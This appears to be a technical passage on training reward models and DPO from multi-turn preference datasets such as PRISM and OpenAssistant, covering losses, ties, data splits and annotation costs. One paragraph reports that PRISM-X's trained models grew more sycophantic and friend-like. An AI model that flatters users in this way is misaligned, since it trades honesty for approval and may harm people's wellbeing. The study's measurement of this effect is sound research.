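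Suppose the model scores the pasta reply 1.2 and the curry reply 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives people's choice, the pasta reply, a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be only 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude one minus the probability of the preferred reply, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore change it very little.

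This formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so it doesn't stop all the scores from drifting upwards together. Kilcher and colleagues could add a penalty to keep the scores from spreading too far. They measured progress by how often the model picked the better reply in held-out pairs whose replies had different ranks.

### Large sets, ties and shared replies

If every sibling set had the same number of replies, the fraction at the front of the loss would only rescale it. In a real tree the sets differ in size, so the developer has to decide how much each one counts. If the dinner question had five replies and each follow-up still had two, ten of the tree's twelve pairs would come from the dinner question.

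| Weighting | Dinner set | Each later set |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts equally | 83% | 8% |
| Each set counts in proportion to *K* − 1 | 67% | 17% |
| Every set counts equally | 33% | 33% |

Pooling all the pairs and averaging them gives the first row, where large opening sets can turn multi-turn data into something close to single-question data. Dividing by the number of pairs within each set gives the last row, but it treats five ranked replies as no more informative than two. The middle row is a compromise that reflects how five scores have only four independent gaps. The gap between the first and third replies, for example, is the sum of the first-to-second and second-to-third gaps.

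Pairs from one set also share replies, so one ranking mistake can make several pairs wrong. If an annotator puts the worst of four replies first, three of the six pairs are wrong. OpenAI's InstructGPT team found that treating each pair as a separate training example made their reward model *overfit*, or memorise its training data and do worse on new pairs. Each reply in a set of *K* appeared in up to *K* − 1 separate updates. They put all the pairs from a set into the same update instead, which also took less computation because the model had to process each reply only once.

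Tied pairs can be discarded or used in training. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, discarded pairs with identical helpfulness scores before DPO, leaving 7,221 of roughly 10,000. This is simple, but the model never learns that some replies are about equally good. Training on ties with a target preference probability of one half teaches this, because the loss is smallest when the model scores both replies equally.

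The same method works when annotators disagree. OpenAssistant merged several people's rankings into one, so a reply that won two votes to one looks the same in the final ranking as a unanimous winner. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows, but with a target of two-thirds for the two-to-one vote, it reaches its minimum at a gap of 0.69 and then rises. Setting that target requires the individual rankings as well as the merged one.

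### From four ratings to pairs

PRISM's scores give developers more to choose from than a ranking does. Suppose a participant scored four opening replies 90, 70, 65 and 20.

| Rule | Pairs kept | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 90–70, 90–65, 90–20, 70–65, 70–20, 65–20 | The size of each gap |
| Chosen against the rest | 90–70, 90–65, 90–20 | The order of the other three |
| Gap of at least 10 | All except 70–65 | Near-ties |
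| Gap of at least 30 | 90–20, 70–20, 65–20 | Every contrast among the three better replies |

Taking all pairs treats a preference of 70 over 65 as equal to one of 90 over 20. But when the same person scored identical replies in PRISM, the scores differed by about six points on average. Pairing only the chosen reply with each of the others leaves out the 70–65 pair, but every remaining pair then depends on the participant's top score. If that score was careless, all three labels may be wrong.

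Requiring a minimum score gap removes much of the noise, but a large gap changes what the assistant learns. With a 30-point minimum, the reply that scored 20 is the rejected reply in every remaining pair, so the assistant learns what to avoid but not how to tell a good reply from a decent one. A fixed gap also excludes people who use a narrow range of scores. Someone who scored four replies 62, 60, 58 and 55 would contribute nothing at a threshold of 10, even if the order was sincere. Rescaling each participant's scores first would help.

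*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) takes all pairs of replies from each PRISM turn and removes those with scores less than 10% apart. It then keeps only people with at least five pairs, requests that a language model judged suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. This leaves 16,705 pairs from 723 people. *P-GenRM* (2026), also on personalised reward models, reuses the resulting benchmark.

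The last filter makes the test very hard. Llama models with no information about the participant picked the preferred reply 52% to 54% of the time, and the best earlier personalised reward model that Ryan and colleagues tested reached 58%. These figures can't be compared with the accuracy of an ordinary reward model on unfiltered pairs, many of which are easy.

Some evidence favors training on pairs of replies with widely different scores. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) used a reward model's scores to choose pairs for DPO, and measured each score in standard deviations from the average reply to the same request. The best pairs usually combined a reply two standard deviations above average with one two below. When the replies in the training pairs were two and one standard deviations above average, Llama 3 8B Instruct won only 34.6% of comparisons in a length-corrected test, much less than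 with wider gaps.

Small sibling sets rarely contain such pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one reply in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average. The expected distance between the best and worst reply is 1.1 standard deviations in a set of two, 2.1 in a set of four and 3.1 in a set of ten. *HelpSteer2* describes using sets of ten at a later stage of training, where a model wrote ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts and a reward model picked the best and worst. People could hardly rank ten replies at every turn of a conversation. But replies from different writers or models may vary more than samples from one model, and a difference that a person noticed may be informative even when it is small.

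### Keeping related examples out of the test set

Developers normally hold back some pairs to test a reward model, but the test can be too easy if they choose these pairs at random. For example, annotators might rank three sibling replies, from best to worst, as pasta, curry, omelette. A model trained on pasta over curry and curry over omelette will get pasta over omelette right without having learned anything general about recipes, because the two score gaps add up to the third. If 80% of pairs go into training at random, the other two pairs will both be in the training set 64% of the time.

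Text also leaks between turns of the same tree. The dessert pair's history includes the pasta reply, so a model trained on the dinner pair has already seen much of the text in the dessert example. Splitting by sibling set would fix the first problem but not this one, so the safe choice is to split by whole tree.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* (2025) shuffles the OpenAssistant trees, assigns 95% to training and 5% to validation, and only then cuts each tree into threads. This order keeps threads that share messages in the same set. In the nine-message tree, for example, two of the four threads from the opening prompt to a final reply begin with the same question and the same pasta recipe.

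Personalised models need stricter splits. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which introduced the training method PRISM-X later used, reserves some PRISM participants for testing. It assigns each of the other participants' conversations whole to either training or testing, so the model can be tested on both new people and new conversations with people seen in training. Ryan and colleagues also split by person, with 40% in training, 10% in validation and 50% in testing.

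When many people judge the same pair of replies, that pair can also leak between the training and test sets. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a dataset in which a language model judged each pair as 50 different PRISM participants, giving about 110,000 judgements. Its training and test sets share no people or pairs, since a model could otherwise do well on an unfamiliar person by remembering which reply most people had preferred.

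Test pairs can still be correlated after a correct split. In Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the median PRISM participant has 22 pairs. If a model's successes on one person's pairs have a correlation of just 0.05, the variance of its measured accuracy is 1 + 21 × 0.05, or about twice what it would be with independent pairs, and the margin of error is about 43% wider. A difference of a point or two between reward models can easily fall within that margin. Resampling whole people or whole trees when estimating the margin would account for the correlation.

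### Which words count

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict a conversation word by word. Kilcher and colleagues masked the user's messages, so the model read them but trained only on the assistant's replies.

Masking the user's messages still leaves earlier replies in the loss. If a developer trains on all four threads of the cooking tree, the pasta and curry recipes each count twice because they appear in two threads, while each final reply counts once. Opening replies repeat more often in deeper trees. The developer can make every reply count once by computing the loss in each thread only on replies that no earlier thread has covered.

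For DPO, masking the history makes no difference as long as both examples contain exactly the same history. DPO takes the difference between the log-probabilities of the conversation that ends in apples and the one that ends in almond cake. Each conversation's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its history and its last reply, so the history cancels in the subtraction.

Cutting the history short matters because it can remove the reason for a label. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* reports a limit of 800 tokens on PRISM text, or about two turns. If the limit removes the cook's first message, the model is still trained to prefer apples to almond cake, even though its input no longer mentions the nut allergy. The paper's training and test sets together contain 10,413 samples, while PRISM has 27,172 turns, so most turns did not become examples.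 The length limit may account for some of the missing ones.

### Learning from the best thread only

Developers can also use rankings without making pairs. They start at the opening prompt, follow the top-ranked reply at each branch and train the assistant to imitate the resulting thread. Tim Dettmers and colleagues did this in 2023 to build Guanaco, a family of open models, using 9,209 conversations from the OpenAssistant trees. Unlike Kilcher and colleagues, they trained on the users' messages as well as the replies.

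In the cooking tree, the best thread is the dinner question, pasta, the dessert question and baked apples, so it includes only two of the six replies. Training on this thread alone leaves out the coconut milk question, even though one of its answers may be excellent, and doesn't teach the assistant what was wrong with the lower-ranked replies. The top-ranked reply in a set may also be bad. OpenAssistant's ranking page let people mark every answer in a set as factually incorrect, and a developer with access to those marks could end the thread there.

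Comparing OpenAssistant's two Falcon models, "top1" and "mix", is a poor test of how many replies to keep. The mix model used the setting "top_k: 2", which presumably kept the top two replies at each branch. Where a branch had only two replies, this would have kept both, so the setting may have had no effect on much of the data. The mix recipe also lists 29,899 OpenAssistant examples and 58,508 from five other sources, including collections of programming and mathematics exercises, so about two-thirds of the training data came from outside OpenAssistant.

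NVIDIA's code, by contrast, keeps every complete thread regardless of rank. This trains the assistant on more varied histories, including those that follow a rejected reply, but it also trains the assistant to imitate the rejected replies. One could instead keep the weaker replies as history and train only on the top-ranked reply that follows them. In the cooking tree, that would add the cream answer without teaching the assistant to suggest the curry.

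### Losses over a whole ranking

*Listwise* losses use a whole ranking at once. A common version treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best reply from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Suppose a reward model scores three replies 2, 1 and 0, matching the annotators' order. The top reply has a probability of *e*²/(*e*² + *e* + 1), or 0.67, of being chosen first, and the second has a probability of *e*/(*e* + 1), or 0.73, of being chosen from the remaining two. The whole ranking has a probability of 0.49, and the loss is the negative log of that, 0.72.

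With two replies there is only one choice to make, so this loss is identical to the pairwise one and can't improve on it in a tree where every message has two replies.

LiPO, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, applies ideas from search engines to this problem. Its main version still adds up losses over pairs, but gives each pair a weight:

weight = |2^*ψ*ᵢ − 2^*ψ*ⱼ| × |1/log(1 + *τ*ᵢ) − 1/log(1 + *τ*ⱼ)|

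In this formula, *ψ* is the quality label of a reply and *τ* is its position in the model's current ranking, with the top reply at 1. The first part is large when the two replies differ a lot in quality. The second part is large when swapping them would change the top of the list, where order matters most, as it does on a search page.

For PRISM's scores of 90, 70, 65 and 20, divided by 100, and a model that already ranks the replies correctly, the 90–20 pair gets 52% of the total weight and the 70–65 pair gets less than 1%. This has roughly the same effect as requiring a minimum gap, but without a cut-off. The weights still depend on how the developer scales the labels, and a ranking without scores doesn't show how large each gap is. LiPO reported better results than DPO on summaries and dialogue, using samples labelled by a reward model. Its lists had up to eight replies, far more than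 most conversation trees offer.

### Direct preference optimization at each turn

DPO replaces the reward model's score with a comparison between the assistant and its frozen copy. For one pair, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( *β* log[π(*y*_w | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_w | *x*)] − *β* log[π(*y*_l | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_l | *x*)] )

π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the assistant writes reply *y* after history *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for the frozen copy. *β* is a setting that controls how far the assistant moves from the copy. At the start of training the two are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.69.

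Suppose training has made the pasta reply twice as probable as it was and the curry reply half as probable. With *β* = 0.5, the expression inside σ is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.69, which gives a forecast of 67% and a loss of 0.41. With *β* = 0.1, the forecast would be only 53%, and training would keep pushing the probabilities of the two replies apart for longer. Doubling the probability of a 100-token reply takes an average increase of only 0.7% per token.

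To train on every turn, the developer sums this loss over the turns, using each turn's own history. For the nine-message tree, the sum has three terms, one for each row of the first table. Longer conversations contribute more terms, so they have more weight in training unless the developer divides each conversation's sum by its number of turns.

The sum treats each label as a judgement of that reply alone, even though the reply's effects may come later. A developer who has passed later outcomes back up the tree can use the same sum, swapping *y*_w and *y*_l wherever the outcome reverses the original label.

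### What DPO learned from PRISM

PRISM-X is a rare test of such training on the people who supplied the labels. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained both the pooled and the personalised model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with *β* = 0.5. The pooled model used the DPO loss above. In the personalised model, a learned ten-token code for each participant came before the conversation. Its loss was an equal mixture of two DPO losses for each pair, one with the participant's own code and one with a generic code for people not in the training data.

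Much of the trained models' advantage over the original Llama was associated with longer replies. Their opening replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that participants would choose a reply by 1.57. The table compares each trained model with the original before and after adjusting for length.

| Measure | Pooled DPO | Pooled DPO, adjusted | Personalised DPO | Personalised DPO, adjusted |
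|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the favourite opening reply | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rating, in points out of 100 | +4.3 | +2.5 | +5.8 | +3.3 |

An odds figure of 1 means no advantage. Adjusting for length removes the pooled model's lead at the opening turn and shrinks the others. The adjusted figures could understate the improvement, since some of the extra text may have been useful. But longer replies tended to score higher in the original PRISM data, and DPO learns whatever separates preferred replies from rejected ones, including length. Balancing length within pairs before training would have been one way to measure how much of the gain came from better content.

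The trained models also became more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points, as graded by the language model GPT-5.4. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after an adjustment for length. The trained models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM instructions had not covered. Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that sycophancy and friend-like behavior may be bad for people in the long run.

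Simulated judges had suggested a much larger benefit from personalisation than real participants' choices did. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* reports that GPT-4o, playing PRISM participants, preferred personalised DPO to ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, with ties counted as wins for both sides. In the PRISM-X openings where real participants picked one of these two kinds of model, they picked the personalised one about 53% of the time.

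Neither study trained a model on the opening pairs alone. PRISM-X shows that PRISM's labels can improve a model, but not how much the later turns contributed.

### Best threads against pairs from the same conversations

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing two ways of using the same choose-and-continue data. It aims to train assistants to help people who don't yet know exactly what they want. A language model played a user with a hidden tree of wishes, from vague ones such as "an animal" to specific ones such as "a tabby cat". The user could ask for a specific wish only after the assistant had brought it up, by asking about it or showing an example.

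Kim and colleagues had both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 reply at each turn, with GPT-4.1 instructed to explore the user's wishes. A program scored each reply by the number of new wishes it uncovered, minus a penalty for length. The conversation continued from the higher-scoring reply for five turns. They generated 500 conversations for each of three tasks (creative writing, technical writing and drawing), at about $0.19 per conversation.

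They then used these conversations in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught a small model to imitate the winning replies, which amounts to training on the best thread. DPO trained on the winning and losing replies at each turn. The table shows how many of the user's wishes each model uncovered in new simulated conversations, on a scale that excludes wishes found by every model or by none.

| Model and training | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
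|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, best thread | 40.7 | 47.1 | 45.4 |
| Llama, pairs | 40.5 | 47.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama, best thread, then pairs | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, best thread | 34.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen, pairs | 42.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| Qwen, best thread, then pairs | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |

On Llama, training on pairs alone did no better than imitation. Using both in sequence helped more, except in technical writing, where the untrained model was just as good. On Qwen, pairs were much better than imitation for creative writing and slightly worse for drawing. The combination had the best technical-writing score in the Qwen rows but the worst drawing score.

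In creative writing, the behaviour of the Qwen models suggests that imitating the winning replies did not teach them when to explore. The untrained model wrote nothing but drafts in 91% of its three-turn runs. After best-thread training, 43% of the runs consisted entirely of questions or sets of options. The model had copied the exploratory style of the winning replies and often failed to settle on a draft. DPO led to a better balance, presumably because the model could learn from the losing replies when exploring was unhelpful.

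The clearest difference appeared on unfamiliar tasks. Kim and colleagues took the Llama models trained on creative writing and tested them on 50 other items, including travel plans and web pages. The untrained model scored 47.8, the best-thread model 35.0, the pairs model 54.6 and the model trained on both 51.8. The test is small and uses a simulated user, but the gap between the best-thread and pairs models is large.

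GPT-4.1 wrote 73% of the winning replies in creative writing, so the small models may have learned something about its style from the pairs, as well as how to explore. The scoring program also had access to the user's hidden wishes, which no annotator would have. It labeled replies based on what they helped the user discover, whereas an ordinary label records only which reply someone liked.

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people work on a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Among those who used the Qwen model trained on both best threads and pairs, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to explore. If each group had 25 people, the trained model's lead over the untrained model is a difference of one person.

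## Annotation cost, drop-off with depth and thin data

Comparing replies at a later turn costs more than comparing opening replies, because somebody first has to produce the preceding conversation. The added cost depends on the layout and on who writes the replies.

### Messages per comparison

Suppose a conversation runs for *T* turns and each judged turn has *b* sibling replies. Every turn adds one user message. In choose-and-continue collection, every turn also adds *b* replies. In final-turn data, only the last turn adds *b* replies, and each earlier turn adds one.

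In a full tree, every reply before the last turn gets a follow-up. The first turn has one user message, the second has *b*, the third has *b*², and so on up to *b*^(*T* − 1). The total is (*b*^*T* − 1)/(*b* − 1) user messages, each with its own sibling set. The last three columns of the table use two replies per user message and five turns, so each sibling set gives one comparison.

| Layout | Messages | Sibling sets | Messages, *b* = 2, *T* = 5 | Comparisons | Messages per comparison |
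|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-turn data | 2*T* − 1 + *b* | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Choose-and-continue | *T*(1 + *b*) | *T* | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Full tree | (1 + *b*)(*b*^*T* − 1)/(*b* − 1) | (*b*^*T* − 1)/(*b* − 1) | 93 | 31 | 3 |

As in the cooking conversation, a full tree takes no more messages per comparison than choose-and-continue collection. But a sixth turn would add three messages to the choose-and-continue conversation and 96 to the tree.

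With a budget of 930 messages, a developer could collect ten full trees or 62 choose-and-continue conversations, each five turns deep. Both give 310 comparisons. The trees give 160 comparisons at the fifth turn, but these come from ten opening requests, so they cover only ten subjects and share much of their history. The choose-and-continue conversations give 62 comparisons at every turn, on 62 subjects. The same budget would cover 84 final-turn conversations, each with one fifth-turn comparison on a different subject. Final-turn data would therefore be best for a developer who wanted only varied comparisons at the fifth turn.

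### Tasks in OpenAssistant

When volunteers write every message, reviewing and ranking add to the work. Under the settings Kilcher and colleagues published, three people reviewed each message and three ranked each sibling set. The nine-message target tree therefore needed 9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings, a total of 45 tasks for three comparisons, or 15 per comparison. Under the same rules, a two-turn conversation with a choice only at the end has five messages and needs 23 tasks for its one comparison.

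The tasks varied in difficulty, and writing an assistant reply often meant looking things up. Reviewers had to complete the whole review form for every opening prompt and assistant reply, but for follow-up user messages the platform required this only one time in ten.

Volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. If each of the 10,968 finished trees took 45 tasks, they would account for about 494,000 of these, or 79%. The real share is probably a little lower, because finished trees averaged 8.4 messages.

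Some of the remaining work went into prompts that never got replies. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of a single opening prompt, and these prompts make up about a third of all messages. Writing prompts was a popular task, so the platform ran a lottery to decide which ones would get replies. If three people had reviewed every prompt left in the lottery, writing and reviewing them would have taken about 209,000 tasks, bringing the total above 625,000. Many of these prompts probably received fewer reviews, or the rules were less strict for part of the project.

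Unanswered prompts give no comparisons, but they are useful in reinforcement learning, which needs requests for the assistant to practise on. Kilcher and colleagues had their model answer unanswered questions at that stage. The surplus of such prompts remained large in OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, which runs to November 2023. By then the project had 13,854 finished trees and 44,550 prompts still unanswered.

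The volunteers were unpaid. If the average task took two minutes and volunteers had earned £9 an hour, the rate PRISM paid, the 625,000 tasks would have cost about £187,500. That is £17 per finished tree, or nearly £6 per comparison.

### When models write the replies

A model can write a reply at a small computing cost, and nobody has to check it for spam, but people still have to write the user's messages and compare the replies. The table shows the number of human tasks per comparison when each judged turn has two replies.

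| Who does what | Full tree or choose-and-continue | Final-turn data, two turns | Final-turn data, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write and review every message, and three people rank | 15 | 23 | 47 |
| Models write the replies; people write and review user messages, and three people rank | 7 | 11 | 23 |
| Models write the replies; one person writes and judges, without reviews | 2 | 3 | 6 |
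| Existing chats supply the history; one person judges | – | 1 | 1 |

Choose-and-continue collection takes 15 tasks in the first row and two in the third. Final-turn data takes the least work only when the history already exists.

The number of tasks doesn't measure how much annotators have to read. A person who stays for a whole five-turn conversation, with two replies to compare at each turn, writes five messages and reads ten replies. If a different person judged each turn, the judge of turn *t* would have to read 2*t* − 1 earlier messages and then the *b* replies. Over *T* turns this adds up to *T*² + *bT* messages, or 35 in the five-turn example.

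Long replies add to the reading time. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which studies users' thoughts during real conversations with AI models, reports assistant replies of about 480 to 810 tokens per turn. Four replies of that size come to roughly 2,000 words, so a judge who did not take part in the conversation would need about eight minutes of reading before judging the fifth turn. Four of PRISM's replies, at 89 words each, would take about a minute and a half. Limiting reply length therefore saves the most money with outside judges.

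### What PRISM paid

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour, and the study took 70 minutes on average. For 1,500 people, that comes to about £15,750, or £1.97 per conversation, 58p per turn and 23p per rated reply. The estimate includes the opening survey but excludes the recruitment platform's fees, the cost of running the models and the researchers' own time. It may be slightly high, because 104 people finished the survey but never started a conversation.

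The conversations averaged 9.3 minutes, not counting the feedback questions afterwards. At £9 an hour, they cost about £11,200 in total, or £1.40 per conversation and 16p per rated reply.

By a rough estimate from these figures, a preference pair from a later turn cost nearly three times as much as one from an opening turn. An opening turn had 3.75 replies on average, which cost about 61p and gave 5.3 pairs, or about 12p per pair. A later turn had two replies, which cost 33p and gave one pair. The difference is smaller if one counts only independent gaps between scores. By that measure, an opening turn cost about 22p per gap, against 33p for a later turn.

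Pay varies widely between projects. Target pay in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a comparison of methods for evaluating chatbots, was $10 an hour for students and crowdworkers and $20 for evaluators from a specialist annotation company. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports rates of $28 to $90 an hour for Community Alignment, depending on the annotator's education and country. Community Alignment's annotators saw about ten replies per conversation, compared with 8.5 in PRISM. If their conversations also took 9.3 minutes, the 90,256 conversations would have cost between $0.4 million and $1.3 million. The conversations may well have taken longer, since annotators sometimes waited minutes for replies.

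### How far the conversations go

PRISM's conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the number still going fell sharply after the second turn. Two turns was both the minimum and the most common length, and the longest conversation had 22. Only 74 participants stopped at two turns every time. Most held some conversations at the minimum and some beyond it, so the short conversations did not come mainly from a small group who did as little as possible.

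Later turns make up 71% of PRISM's turns but supply only 31% of its preference pairs. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs at the opening turn, and later turns add 19,161. With four replies to every opening message, there would have been 48,066 opening pairs, and later turns would have supplied 28.5% of all pairs. Some replies failed or arrived late, which removed opening pairs and slightly raised the later turns' share.

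Every conversation had a second turn, so 8,011 of the 19,161 later pairs come from that turn and have only one earlier exchange as history.

| Share of preference pairs (rounded) | Opening turn | Second turn | Third turn or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Community Alignment | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| OpenAssistant's nine-message target tree | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The row for Community Alignment assumes that every conversation had at least two turns and counts three pairs for each choice. Community Alignment's conversations were shorter on average than PRISM's, but more of its pairs come from later turns because annotators saw four replies at each turn. Adding candidates at later turns balanced the data more than longer conversations did.

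Near-ties probably further reduce the later turns' share of usable pairs in PRISM. With a threshold of five points, Kirk and colleagues counted about 20% of opening pairs as ties. They do not give the figure for later turns, where scores were closer together. If 40% of later pairs were ties, the later turns' share would fall from 31% to 25%.

Neither OpenAssistant release includes a count of trees by depth. The target of nine messages per tree suggests that two turns were typical. The platform capped tree depth at five, but a tree that stops at nine messages can get that deep only if some earlier branches stay short. Finished trees averaged 8.4 messages in the first release and 9.8 in the second, so some must have grown beyond the two-turn plan. The released files list each message's parent, so readers can compute the exact distribution.

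These lengths are weak evidence of how long people would talk to an assistant without pay or a required minimum. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, uses PRISM as a second source of data but rules it out for estimating how often people naturally continue a conversation. In the study's commercial data, 670 of 1,749 usable records (38%) were English conversations with more than one turn.

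*ThoughtTrace* also reports that nearly 60% of conversations in WildChat and more than 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large collections of chat logs, were shorter than 1,000 tokens. That leaves room for only one or two exchanges if the replies are as long as those in *ThoughtTrace*. A preference dataset in which every conversation has at least two turns already over-represents longer conversations. That may be sensible because models do worse in long conversations, but the mix of lengths doesn't reflect ordinary use.

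Drop-off also complicates comparisons between turns. Conversations that reach a fifth turn differ from those that stopped at the second, so a change in the average score might only reflect which conversations lasted. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* avoids this problem by following the same conversations, those with at least five user messages, through their first five turns. Researchers could do the same with PRISM's scores, but they would have to discard most of the conversations.

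### Few judgements per person

The median PRISM participant had six conversations and made 19 comparisons. The median Community Alignment annotator had 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, and one annotator had 249 conversations.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone prefers shorter replies, and each comparison offers a shorter reply and a longer one. If the person picks the shorter reply in 13 of 19 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the researcher cannot rule out that the person has no preference. If the person picks it in 46 of 67, the rate is almost the same, but the margin is about 11 points, so the researcher can rule that out.

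Comparisons within one conversation are not independent. If the choices in a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 19 PRISM comparisons are equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the 67 in Community Alignment to about 51. For the same number of judgements, longer conversations therefore give less information about each person. Twenty judgements would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones if they came from ten two-turn conversations, but about 11 if they came from four five-turn conversations.

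OpenAssistant's 13,500 or so volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but a small number of them contributed a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that these volunteers' tastes are probably over-represented. More data per person is useful for studying individuals, but it can distort an assistant trained on everyone's pooled labels. Developers can limit this by capping the number of pairs they use from any one person.

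Ratings of whole conversations are scarcer still, because each rater gives only one per conversation, however long it is. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* used 100 conversations for each of four chatbots, enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in a whole-conversation rating 80% of the time. Detecting a difference half that size as reliably would take about 400 conversations per chatbot.

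### Few judgements per prompt

People who write their own messages rarely ask the same thing. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found only 40 cases in which two or more participants had rated an identical reply to an identical message. Just two people had rated the reply in 26 of these cases, and many of the messages were greetings. The highest and lowest scores for the same reply were 35 points apart on average, compared with about six when one person scored identical replies. Some of the 35-point gap must come from people using the slider differently, but its size suggests real disagreement too.

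Looser matches provide slightly more data. Fourteen participants asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not, and 14 asked what the model thought about abortion. The largest group was the 60 people who said "Hello". Because participants chose their own topics, these groups are not random samples of the people in the study.

Each of Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts had at least ten annotators. Ten annotators are enough to show that people disagree, but the margin of error on the share who favour a reply is still around 30 percentage points. Researchers can reduce it by pooling many prompts of the same kind.

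A single judgement per turn also leaves errors uncorrected. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues accepted only raters who passed at least 75% of their comprehension checks, but these raters still agreed on the best of three replies only 67% of the time. They note that training can work well despite such noise if there are enough labels.

Whether to have several annotators rank the same replies depends on how much work it takes to produce those replies. If one annotator picks the better of two replies 70% of the time, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time. Under OpenAssistant's rules, volunteers completed 12 tasks to produce a sibling set before anyone ranked it, so using three rankings instead of one raised the total only from 13 tasks to 15. When a model writes the replies and one person writes the prompt and judges the replies, adding two judges would double the work from two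 tasks to four, and the new judges would have to read the conversation history first. In that case, collecting new conversations is often a better use of the money.

This reasoning treats disagreement as error. When people disagree because their values differ, as they may about religion, a majority vote hides what researchers were trying to measure.

### Ways to get more depth for the money

OpenAssistant divided the work into *single-step tasks*, so a volunteer could write one message or rank one sibling set and leave. Another volunteer could then continue from the last message, so the conversation didn't depend on one person staying. In a live conversation, if 15% of participants left before each new turn, only about half would reach the fifth.

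The platform also kept at most 100 trees growing at a time. It favoured messages with fewer than two replies when handing out reply tasks, since a lone reply gives no comparison. These rules seem to have worked, because 76% of the trees outside the prompt lottery were complete. But every new volunteer had to read the conversation history, and nobody judged a whole conversation as its user. Single-step tasks are therefore much better for collecting data on general quality than on individual preferences.

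*Pruning* means following up only some of the replies. For example, a project could follow up both opening replies, then continue each branch only from its preferred reply. With two replies per turn and five turns, this takes nine sibling sets and 27 messages, compared with 93 messages for the full tree and 30 for two separate choose-and-continue conversations. It also shows where the rejected opening reply would have led. After the opening reply, though, the history in each branch still contains only replies that annotators preferred.

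*Simulated users* remove most of the human work. The simulated five-turn conversations that Kim and colleagues used to train their models cost about $0.19 each, so a full tree of 31 sibling sets would cost around $1.20 at the same price per turn. That is less than PRISM paid for one conversation with a person. But a simulated user can react less critically than a real one, as in the document-editing experiment where the simulator accepted bad edits. It would be sensible to have the simulator write follow-ups and people judge the replies, at least on subjects where an outsider can tell a good answer from a bad one. This would not work for questions about the user's own values or circumstances, because the simulator has none.

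The most promising option is probably *targeted branching*, which means continuing from the preferred reply and, at selected turns, from the rejected one too. In a five-turn conversation with two replies per turn, following up the rejected reply after one turn in five would add only 16% more messages. The best turns to choose are those where judging replies on sight is least reliable, such as when one reply asks a clarifying question and the other answers directly, or when the two have nearly equal scores.

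One follow-up to each reply is often too few to settle which reply is better, as in the pudding example. Five follow-ups to each of two replies, with one answer to each follow-up, take 20 messages. Doing this at 100 selected turns would add 2,000 messages, or 13%, to a project with 1,000 five-turn conversations and 15,000 messages. Doing it at every turn except the last in each conversation would add 80,000.

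None of these methods has several people judge the same replies deep in a conversation, and neither PRISM nor Community Alignment provides such judgements. A project could collect them by taking 100 finished conversations with short replies, picking one sibling set from the third turn of each, and showing it with its history to ten new people. At two minutes per judgement and £9 an hour, the 1,000 judgements would cost about £300, or 2% of what PRISM paid its participants.
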